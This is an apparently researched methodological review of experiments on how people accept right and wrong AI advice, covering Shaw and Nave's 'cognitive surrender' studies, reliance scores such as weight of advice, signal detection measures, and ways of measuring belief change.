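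With any of these methods, the result depends on how much participants know. Jones and colleagues tried out their 30 two-option questions on 90 students, who got 47% right, no better than guessing. In the main experiments, advisers who argued for the truth did better than advisers who argued for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. If people can't tell whether an answer is correct, the fact that they follow a wrong one is poor evidence that they were careless.

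### Giving the advice

If participants have to ask for advice, the researcher learns how often they turn to the model. But the people who ask may differ from those who don't, and they may ask mainly about the questions they find hardest. The last experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* instead displayed advice beside every question, so the comparison of right and wrong advice included every participant. Which arrangement is more realistic depends on the product. People choose to open a chatbot, whereas the AI summary above search results appears automatically.

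Participants can answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, which shows each change of mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that counts only the cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. This leaves out people who would have made the same mistake anyway. However, answering first gives people something to compare with the model's answer, which the manager lacked when she asked where to launch the jar. Collecting only a final answer comes closer to her situation, but it requires a group without AI to show how many people would have been wrong unaided.

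Choosing the share of wrong answers involves a similar compromise. With seven questions and half the answers wrong, a participant sees three or four errors. If one answer in 20 were wrong, about 70% of participants would see none, and the study would need far more people. But a chatbot that is wrong half the time is much less reliable than the ones people are used to, and participants may notice, although Jones and colleagues found that people did not learn to discount even a model that was always wrong unless they saw the correct answers.

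Experimenters also choose the stakes, the time limit and the feedback. Paying for correct answers tests whether people accept wrong answers because they have little reason to care. Setting a time limit tests whether they accept them because they have no time to think. Feedback after each question motivates participants, but it also lets them learn how reliable the model is.

Planting errors means misleading people, so the experimenter has to tell them afterwards. The consent form that Jones and colleagues used warned participants that the study involved some deception and promised a full debriefing. Such a warning may make people more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiment may underestimate how often they follow errors. The debriefing should also correct each false answer, because participants who hear only that "some answers were wrong" may still believe them.

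### Shaw and Nave's first experiment

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments and a small online repeat of the first. Together, these covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one question. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the person has to work out the price of the ball.

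The right answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Every question in the test has a tempting wrong answer that simple arithmetic can rule out. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions because many people know the originals. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* found that 44% of 2,272 people had seen such puzzles before, and that they scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the others.

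In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory. A randomly chosen 121 had no AI, and the other 238 could use or ignore the chatbot beside each question. On each question, the chatbot was randomly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

Participants without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These percentages include questions on which participants never opened the chat. They opened it on 54.4% of the trials with a right answer and 52.8% of those with a wrong one. When they opened it, they adopted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. They were somewhat more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones, but the difference is small considering how little arithmetic it takes to expose the error.

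Participants also rated their confidence in their answers once, after the last question. The average was 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it. Shaw and Nave treat this as inflated confidence, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time. But part of the increase was justified. Across the trials where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong, people who had it got about 51% correct on average, roughly five points more than people without it. Their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, so better answers explain only about half of the increase.

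GPT-4o's ability hardly matters here, because hidden instructions determined whether its answers were right. But much better models have long been available, and they may have changed what participants expect. Someone who has spent a year using them has more reason to trust a chatbot's arithmetic, and could well follow a planted error more readily than people did in these experiments.

### What the 80% refers to

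News coverage has tended to oversimplify the result. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) states that "people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time", but that figure covers only the trials on which participants chose to consult the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8% of the trials where its answer was wrong, and followed the answer on 79.8% of those. They therefore followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all the trials where the chatbot would have given one.

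Even the 42% figure overstates how many errors the chatbot caused. People without AI got 54.2% of the questions wrong, and people given wrong chatbot answers got 68.5% wrong. So in 100 trials with a wrong answer, participants followed the chatbot about 42 times but made only about 14 more mistakes than they would have made alone. In most of the other 28 or so cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway, because the planted error was the one that comes to mind first. The 14 is a net figure, since the wrong answer may also have prompted a few people to think again. A future experiment could separate these cases by planting an error that hardly anyone makes unaided, such as 15 cents for the ball, so that nearly every answer of 15 cents would have come from the chatbot.

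Shaw and Nave's classification of answers has a related problem. Across all their experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which the paper counts as cognitive surrender. They gave the right answer 19.7% of the time, which it counts as cognitive offloading, and a different wrong answer the remaining 7.1%. The answer alone doesn't establish either label. Someone who gave the chatbot's answer may have worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then seen the same answer from the chatbot, while someone who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle offloaded very little of the thinking.

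The 79.8% also describes a self-selected group, because participants chose whether to open the chat. People who trusted AI more opened it more often, and people who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less. The figure doesn't show how those who left it closed would have behaved if the answer had appeared on their screens. The comparison between 45.8% and 31.5% avoids this problem, because the study randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

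Selection is a more serious problem in the later experiments, because Shaw and Nave often divide participants into "AI-Users", who consulted the chatbot at least twice, and "Independents", who did so once or never. In the second experiment, the AI-Users scored higher on trust and slightly lower on enjoyment of thinking. The statistical tests for these differences have more than 2,000 degrees of freedom, although the experiment had only 485 participants. Shaw and Nave therefore seem to have counted each person several times, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

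### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and 257 people as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question. On that question, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit had little effect on how often people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). It reduced their adoption of right answers from 80.3% to 67.4%, perhaps because opening the chat used up time and some people never submitted an answer.

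When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to almost ten times the odds, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes similarly mixed evidence on time pressure from other research and suggests that its effect may depend on the task.

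For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. They randomly chose 238 to receive 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. The others received no feedback and no pay for accuracy.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
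| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers followed, after consulting | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed, after consulting | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Pay and feedback clearly made people more discriminating. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones. But nothing suggests that a wrong chatbot hurt their scores less. Without pay and feedback, participants scored 11.7 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than on the question they answered alone. With pay and feedback, they scored 18.7 points lower. Motivated people solve more of these puzzles by themselves, so a wrong chatbot can mislead them on more questions they would have answered correctly. The difference between the two losses could also be chance, since each person answered only one question alone.

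The experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback made people reject more errors. Participants with feedback could see that the chatbot kept giving wrong answers, and might have stopped believing it even if they didn't care about the 20 cents. A design with four groups (pay only, feedback only, both and neither) would separate the two effects.

### Who follows wrong answers

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They then took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

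Trust had the most consistent effect. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot, enough to raise an even chance to 78%. The same difference in fluid intelligence lowered an even chance to about 19%. Need for cognition had no reliable effect once people had consulted the chatbot, but those who scored high on it opened the chat less and gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed a wrong answer. With all three experiments combined, each measure predicted whether people followed a wrong answer or corrected it. Jones and colleagues, using different questions and longer conversations, also found that people with a high need for cognition were best able to resist a persuasive adviser.

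These correlations don't show that trust causes people to follow errors. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so people who had just adopted several of the chatbot's answers may have reported more trust as a result. People with higher fluid intelligence may have rejected more errors because they could solve the problems themselves, even if they were no more inclined to check the chatbot's answers. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that, according to several studies, the Cognitive Reflection Test largely measures numerical and other cognitive ability, and anyone who can work out the price of the ball will see that the chatbot is wrong. An experimenter could separate ability from the inclination to check by using questions that only require looking at a source, such as the sales table in the manager's other window.

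### A third system, or automation bias renamed

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, a division that Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. On the bat-and-ball question, System 1 produces the wrong answer, 10 cents, and System 2 has to correct it. Shaw and Nave propose that AI is a System 3, which they define as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic. It can assist or replace the other two. They use "automation bias" for particular errors and "cognitive surrender" for a broader dependence in which the user stops deliberating altogether.

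Shaw and Nave's main evidence does not distinguish surrender from automation bias, because Skitka's students also did better when a simple cockpit aid was right and worse when it failed. Shaw and Nave argue that their third experiment helps, because feedback about errors should weaken ordinary deference. Feedback did weaken deference considerably, as automation bias would predict. Participants still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, but they had little opportunity to learn from a handful of questions and a chatbot that was right about half the time. Shaw and Nave also predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but participants in this task gave only answers.

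Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, accept the findings but reject the theory. They argue that cognitive surrender is what philosophers have long called epistemic deference, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect a confident human adviser giving the same answers to produce the same results. If AI differs from that adviser only in speed, scale or availability, they see no need for a new cognitive system. They also find the theory inconsistent because it treats AI as a system of the mind, while people surrender to something outside themselves. Some of them have a rival theory to defend, in which AI is a "System 0" that shapes what people see before they begin to think.

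Shaw and Nave had already answered a similar challenge in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). Nave replied that AI, unlike any human adviser, takes almost no effort to use, is always available and never tires. Shaw added that a doctor or lawyer is an expert in one field, whereas people can consult AI about anything. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), they also argue that human experts hesitate, hedge and sometimes admit ignorance, which prompts listeners to evaluate the advice, while AI gives few such signals.

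Availability and breadth might lead people to defer to AI more often, but these are differences of degree, as the critics say. The missing signs of doubt could matter within a single consultation, but the experiments can't show this because the chatbot's instructions made it present its errors confidently and no human adviser took part.

The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. This counts somewhat against Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' prediction that a human would do just as well. But the human advisers were other participants who wrote their own arguments, so participants may have followed the AI more often because it wrote more fluently. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, which also counts somewhat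 against their prediction. To test it properly, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same wrong answers in the same confident words and tell a random half that the answers came from a human expert.

Even if people were clearly more likely to follow an answer labelled as coming from AI, that would not establish a third system of thought, since people also defer more to some humans than to others. For now, automation bias and deference can explain what participants did, and researchers can use Shaw and Nave's method without adopting their theory. Following the chatbot could also be reasonable, because nobody had told participants how often it was wrong, and many may have had good reason to expect a correct answer. Their errors still look like credulity because they could have checked the answer in a few seconds by adding two prices.

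## Scoring acceptance and deciding how much is too much

Someone who copies a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question has made an avoidable mistake, but that doesn't mean she should copy less. A person who copies everything adopts all the model's errors and may still get more answers right than a person who checks badly. Researchers therefore need a way to score acceptance, but the same person can do well on one of the usual scores and badly on another.

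Suppose the manager answers 100 yes-or-no questions about last year's sales, such as whether online sales grew in March. After each answer she sees the model's answer and can change her own.

| Before she sees the advice | Questions | What she then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 30 | Keeps her answer | 30 |
| Only the model is right | 40 | Switches on 30 | 30 |
| Only she is right | 20 | Holds firm on 8 | 8 |
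| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

A user who would have scored 50% alone scores 68% with the model. The advice helped her a great deal, but she would have scored 70% by copying every answer.

### Agreement and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the model's. The manager's rate is 82%, which exaggerates the model's influence because she had already given the same answer as the model on 40 of the questions. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that some researchers therefore use the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the model's. She switched on 42 of the 60 questions where she and the model disagreed, or 70%. Neither figure measures whether she switched on the right questions.

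When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If the manager expects to sell 400 jars, the model predicts 600 and she settles on 550, the weight is 150/200 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

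Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, showed them advice from GPT-4o and let them answer again. The share of trials that counted as reliance depended heavily on the cut-off. It was 79.7% if any movement towards the advice counted, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost exactly. Averaging how far people moved towards the advice would also have been misleading, because most people either kept their own estimate or took GPT-4o's. An average of halfway could mean that half the people ignored the advice and half copied it.

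The formula also breaks down when the advice is close to the first answer. One participant started at 600, received advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped values above 5 or below −5. Even a sensible weight does not show whether the person moved towards the truth. In this experiment, poor advice was as common as good advice, and the average error was 45.7% before people saw the advice and 47.0% afterwards.

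### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that take account of who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the model's right answer / questions where only the model was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / questions where only the person was right

The manager's ratios are 30/40 = 0.75 and 8/20 = 0.40. Low AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low self-reliance indicates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the questions on which the person and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. The ratios therefore require a first answer from each person. Shaw and Nave's participants did not give one, so their experiment cannot be scored this way.

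Either ratio is easy to misread by itself. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier that was right on half of the reviews. Among participants who received no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. These participants followed wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they followed right advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. The paper interprets the self-reliance figure as a good ability to recognise wrong advice, but someone who never changed an answer would have perfect self-reliance.

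A score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can also mislead, because it can rise just because people accept more advice, provided that most of it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it did not, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes three main views of appropriate reliance and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields.

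The manager's results show why researchers find it hard to agree. She lost 12 questions by following wrong advice and 10 by rejecting right advice, so a researcher who counts mistakes would say she relied on the model too much. A researcher who compares her 68% with the model's 70% would say she relied on it too little. Both are using correct numbers, but neither conclusion describes her main problem, which was choosing the wrong moments to override the model. She overrode it 18 times and was right only 8 times, and on yes-or-no questions overriding raises her score only if she is right more than half the time.

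### Telling right from wrong and being ready to accept

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice of either kind. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises it, an observer responds whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to advice from AI. The user accepts any answer that seems plausible enough to her. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones.

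If H is the share of right answers she follows and F the share of wrong answers she follows, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the manager follows right and wrong answers equally often, and a higher d′ means she distinguishes them better. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it. On the questions where she and the model disagreed, H is 0.75 and F is 0.60, so d′ is 0.42 and c is −0.46.

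The follow rates from several studies can be converted in the same way.

| People and task | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a chatbot, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Puzzles with a chatbot, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Puzzles with a chatbot, third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |
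| Fake hotel reviews, no explanations | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Ten data sets, including skin cancer and deepfakes | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The puzzles come from Shaw and Nave, and the hotel reviews from Schemmer and colleagues. The ten data sets are those Berger and colleagues reanalysed. They contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, mostly using AI systems that were not language models. Most of these groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong, but Shaw and Nave's participants leaned strongly towards accepting advice, while people in the other studies leaned towards rejecting it.

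The people in Berger and colleagues' data rejected the AI's advice too often. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62% of the time. They mostly kept their first answer and were right in about 52% of these cases, so accepting the advice every time would have made them right about ten percentage points more often.

The two kinds of study differ in procedure as well as technology. Schemmer's and Berger's figures cover only cases in which people had already committed to a different answer. Shaw and Nave's participants had not committed to an answer beforehand, and some would have given the chatbot's answer anyway, which raises both follow rates. Bo and colleagues argue that experiments which collect only one answer can produce artificially high overreliance, because participants have less reason to engage with the task. Some of the acceptance Shaw and Nave observed may therefore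 come from the procedure.

### Putting a price on each kind of mistake

Neither the two ratios nor d′ and c measure how much a person loses by making mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's answer and the model's answer, and chooses the answer more likely to be right. The method uses five quantities, shown here for the manager.

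| Quantity | Meaning | Manager's value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | How often she takes the model's answer when they disagree | 42/60 = 70% |
| Rational baseline | The better of always using her own answers and always using the model's | 70% |
| Rational benchmark | The score of the ideal decision-maker | 90% |
| Benchmark at her reliance level | The ideal decision-maker's score if forced to take the model's answer as often as she did | 88% |
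| Actual performance | Her own score | 68% |

The benchmark is 90% because neither answer was right on ten questions. To reach it, the ideal decision-maker takes the model's answer on 40 of the 60 disagreements, while the manager took it on 42. If the ideal decision-maker also had to take it on 42, two of those switches would be mistakes and the score would fall to 88%.

Guo and colleagues then divide the manager's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss, the points lost by following the model too often or too rarely, is 90 − 88 = 2. Discrimination loss, the points lost by following it on the wrong questions, is 88 − 68 = 20. They divide both by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 20 points, so the losses become 0.1 and 1.0. The manager relied on the model slightly too much, but this accounts for only 2 of the 22 points she lost.

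This calculation assumes that the ideal decision-maker can always tell which answer is right, which may be impossible from what is on the screen. Guo and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound. They obtain a lower bound by grouping similar questions and checking who tends to be right in each group. Suppose 30 of the manager's 60 disagreements concern national totals, on which the model is right 28 times, and the other 30 concern regions, on which it is right 12 times. Someone who knew only this would follow the model on totals and herself on regions, and would score 76%. Against that benchmark, the manager's reliance loss is 2.4 points and her discrimination loss is 5.6, so poor discrimination is still the larger problem. If nothing distinguished the model's errors from its right answers, the best policy would be to copy every answer, which would score 70%.

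Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suggested that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on it too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from seeing the participants' answers. People in an experiment like that should almost never override the AI, so it can't show much about when overriding is the right choice.

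### Credulity or sensible deference

Shaw and Nave's participants had a c of −1.14 in the first experiment. Whether this was too ready depends on how often the chatbot is right. A user should accept an answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong, given how plausible it seems to her. If p is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, and following a wrong answer costs as much as rejecting a right one, her threshold is in the best place when:

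p / (1 − p) = e^(−c × d′)

With a d′ of 0.62 and a c of −1.14, the right-hand side is about 2.03, which makes p about 67%. The participants' readiness to accept answers was therefore ideal for a chatbot that is right on two questions in three. The chatbot in the experiment was right on half, so they accepted its answers too readily. If it had been right on more than two-thirds, they would not have accepted them readily enough, and above about 73% they would have made more correct decisions by accepting everything than by choosing as they did.

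The same experiment also shows when having the chatbot is better than not having it. Since participants' accuracy was 71.0% when it was right, 31.5% when it was wrong and 45.8% without it, access breaks even when:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

This gives a p of about 36%, so a chatbot that is wrong on almost two-thirds of the questions would still leave people no worse off on average. If it were right on 95%, people with access would score about 69%, compared with 95% if they copied every answer. Most of that gap comes from questions on which they never opened the chat, so by this standard they didn't consult it enough.

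These thresholds depend on several assumptions:

- **Pooled rates.** The follow rates combine everyone's answers, which can make discrimination look worse than it is. If two people each have a d′ of 1 but one leans towards accepting and the other towards rejecting, by half a unit each, their pooled rates give a d′ of 0.88. Calculating d′ for each person would be better, but a typical participant saw only about two wrong answers in the chat, and z is infinite for someone who followed all or none of them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Two out of two becomes 2.5/3, or 83%. This makes the calculation possible, but two answers still reveal very little about anyone.
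- **Equal variance.** The formulas assume that the plausibility of right answers varies as much as that of wrong ones. One pair of follow rates can't test this. Confidence ratings for each answer could, because they show what people would have accepted with a stricter or looser threshold.
- **Unchanged behaviour.** People who discovered that a chatbot was wrong on two-thirds of questions would probably stop using it, and people who found it almost always right might consult it more and check it less.
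- **Equal costs.** Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person then finds the right one. In Shaw and Nave's combined data, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer did so about 74% of the time. If correct rejections are worth 74% as much, the 67% threshold falls to about 60%. Higher stakes push it the other way. If following an error costs ten times as much as rejecting a right answer, the same readiness to accept is ideal only for a chatbot that is right about 95% of the time.

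On these figures, much of what the participants did looks like sensible deference. If the chatbot had been as accurate as they probably expected, accepting more of its answers would have improved their scores. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that when errors have no recognisable pattern, people should always follow whichever adviser is right more often, because looking harder won't help them detect the errors.

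Checking also takes effort. At the third experiment's rate of 20 cents per correct answer, a participant who expected the chatbot to be wrong once in 20 questions could gain at most about one cent per question by checking, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. Participants without this payment had no financial reason to check.

This defence wrongly treats d′ as fixed. The formula gives the best threshold for people who distinguish right answers from wrong ones as poorly as these participants did, but the participants could have done much better with some simple arithmetic. In the third experiment, d′ was 0.31 without pay or feedback and 1.22 with both, while c moved only from −1.00 to −0.81. People given both were much better at spotting errors but only slightly more reluctant to accept answers in general. Part of the difference may reflect who chose to open the chat, and part may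 be because motivated people solved more puzzles themselves. But it still suggests that d′ was low in the other groups largely because people made little effort.

A high follow rate is therefore poor evidence of credulity, and so is a negative c. A low d′ is better evidence, provided that the errors were easy to detect and worth detecting. The manager could have checked the model's reading with one glance at the sales table, and the launch budget depended on that reading. Even if the model misreads only one table in 100, avoiding a 1% chance of misdirecting a $50,000 budget is worth $500, far more than a few seconds of her time.

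These scores don't show whether a person had any view of the model's reliability. A user who accepts most answers because she knows the model is usually right can have the same d′ and c as a user who has never thought about it. An experimenter could distinguish them by truthfully telling some people that the model is right 60% of the time and others 95%, and showing both groups the same answers to a few test questions. If people defer sensibly, c will be much lower in the 95% group. If c hardly differs, people are accepting answers regardless of how reliable the source is, which is close to what credulity means.

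### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As models improve, their users see fewer errors and should be expected to miss a larger share of them, even if they remain just as attentive. The same should be true of a user who has a d′ of 2, better than any group in the studies above, and who always sets the best threshold for the model she is using, counting a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad.

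| Model's answers that are wrong | Errors she catches | Errors she misses per 1,000 answers | Right answers she rejects per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 34 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

Her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones is the same in every row. She catches a smaller share of the better models' errors because most of their suspicious-looking answers turn out to be right, so she learns to accept them. The number of errors she accepts still falls, from 79 to nine. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong may therefore overestimate both the share of errors that people catch in everyday use and the number they adopt.

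The best threshold depends on the stakes. If following an error is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the user of the model that is wrong once in 20 should be as suspicious as if half its answers were wrong. She would then catch 84% of the errors, but she would also reject about 150 right answers in every 1,000. Few people would put up with that for long, which is a reason to look for easier ways to check answers instead of asking users to be more suspicious.

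Automation complacency makes matters worse because people also stop checking the evidence. A user who no longer opens the sales table has less evidence, so her d′ falls along with her threshold. How well people monitor automation depends partly on competing tasks, as described in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and partly on the automation's reliability and consistency, according to Parasuraman and Riley. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates an operator on a computer and reproduces the established findings that complacency depends on how much the automation's reliability varies and on whether the operator has to take back control from time to time.

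This research mostly concerns machines that people supervise continuously, such as autopilots. A language model's user usually reads one answer at a time, so the findings may not fully carry over, but the basic difficulty does. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* points out that people working with an AI system often do worse than the system would alone, and attributes this to how they interact with highly reliable systems. The manager's 68% is a mild case. As the model improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

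*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that vigilance can fade quickly when people use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and on two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result.

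When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it 12 of 24 times. When one correct task came in between, they caught it only 1 of 11 times. A single correct task is very little evidence that an agent which has just failed is now reliable, so lapsed attention explains the large drop better than a sensible change of threshold does. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described the same habit over a longer period, checking a system's work at first and then handing the task over once it seemed to be doing well.

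The evidence is thin, however, because the comparison involves 18 people and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The tasks also varied in difficulty. Participants caught between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, although the difference remained significant when the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, participants did no better on hidden defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. Seeing their results may have helped more. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second.

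Dissanayake and colleagues also did not vary how often the agent was wrong. Two of every three pieces of code were faulty, so nobody experienced the long runs of correct work that a good agent produces. To test the effect of rarer errors, an experimenter could give one group a model that misreads one sales table in five and another group a model that misreads one in 50, and tell each group the true rate. After a long series of tables, both groups would receive the same planted error, and the software would record who compared the answer with the table. People in the second group have good reason to check less often. But if they skip the comparison even when it takes a few seconds and a large sum depends on the answer, they are checking less than the model's reliability can justify.

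## Measuring belief, confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

When the manager puts the launch budget into the website, she may be convinced that online sales grew, think it slightly more likely than not, or have no opinion and need to spend the money somewhere. If she is convinced, she will repeat the claim to her director and build next year's plan on it, but if she was guessing, she will probably drop it as soon as somebody questions it. Researchers can distinguish these cases in several ways, each with its own bias.

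| Method | What the manager would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before and after | Rate how likely it is that online sales grew, both before and after reading the model's answer | High first ratings tend to fall by themselves, and the first rating can influence the second |
| Confidence scale | Say how sure she is of her answer | The question may encourage her to guess |
| Bet | Choose whether to stake money on her answer | Her choice also reflects her attitude to risk |
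| Abstention option | Answer "I don't know" if she prefers | Bored participants may use it to save effort |
| Source label | Read an answer that the label attributes to a model or to a colleague | She may not notice or believe the label |
| Delayed follow-up | Answer again weeks later | Some participants don't return, and others have learned the truth elsewhere |

### Ratings, bets, labels and follow-ups

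The simplest way to measure a change of belief is to ask for the same rating twice and subtract. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then to rate it again after a model had argued against it. The analysis included only people who started at 50 or above. Some of them would have given a lower number the second time anyway, because ratings fluctuate and the researchers had selected high ones. This effect is called regression to the mean. To measure it, the researchers had a comparison group chat with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory, so regression explains only about a tenth of the fall.

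The researchers also checked whether their procedure had produced the change. Participants normally wrote out their evidence before first rating their belief, which might have altered that rating. When one group gave the rating first, belief fell by about the same amount. Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Telling one group beforehand that the model would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. However, these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the effect, so smaller distortions remain possible.

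People who bet on their answers can lose money by overstating their confidence. Suppose the manager wins 10 cents if her answer is right, loses 10 cents if it is wrong and gets nothing if she abstains. On average, she gains by answering only if she is more than 50% likely to be right. But a cautious person may abstain at 60%, and someone who enjoys answering may answer at 40%. An experimenter can reduce this problem by offering her a choice between a prize if her answer is right and a lottery ticket for the same prize. If she prefers betting on her answer to a ticket with a 70% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, she thinks her answer is about 75% likely to be right. This method takes longer to explain, and participants who misunderstand it give meaningless numbers.

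Labels help separate the influence of a source from that of its arguments. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment in which people who believed they were talking to a human expert reduced their conspiracy belief about as much as those who knew they were talking to AI. A label works only if participants believe it, so researchers should ask them afterwards who they thought had written the text.

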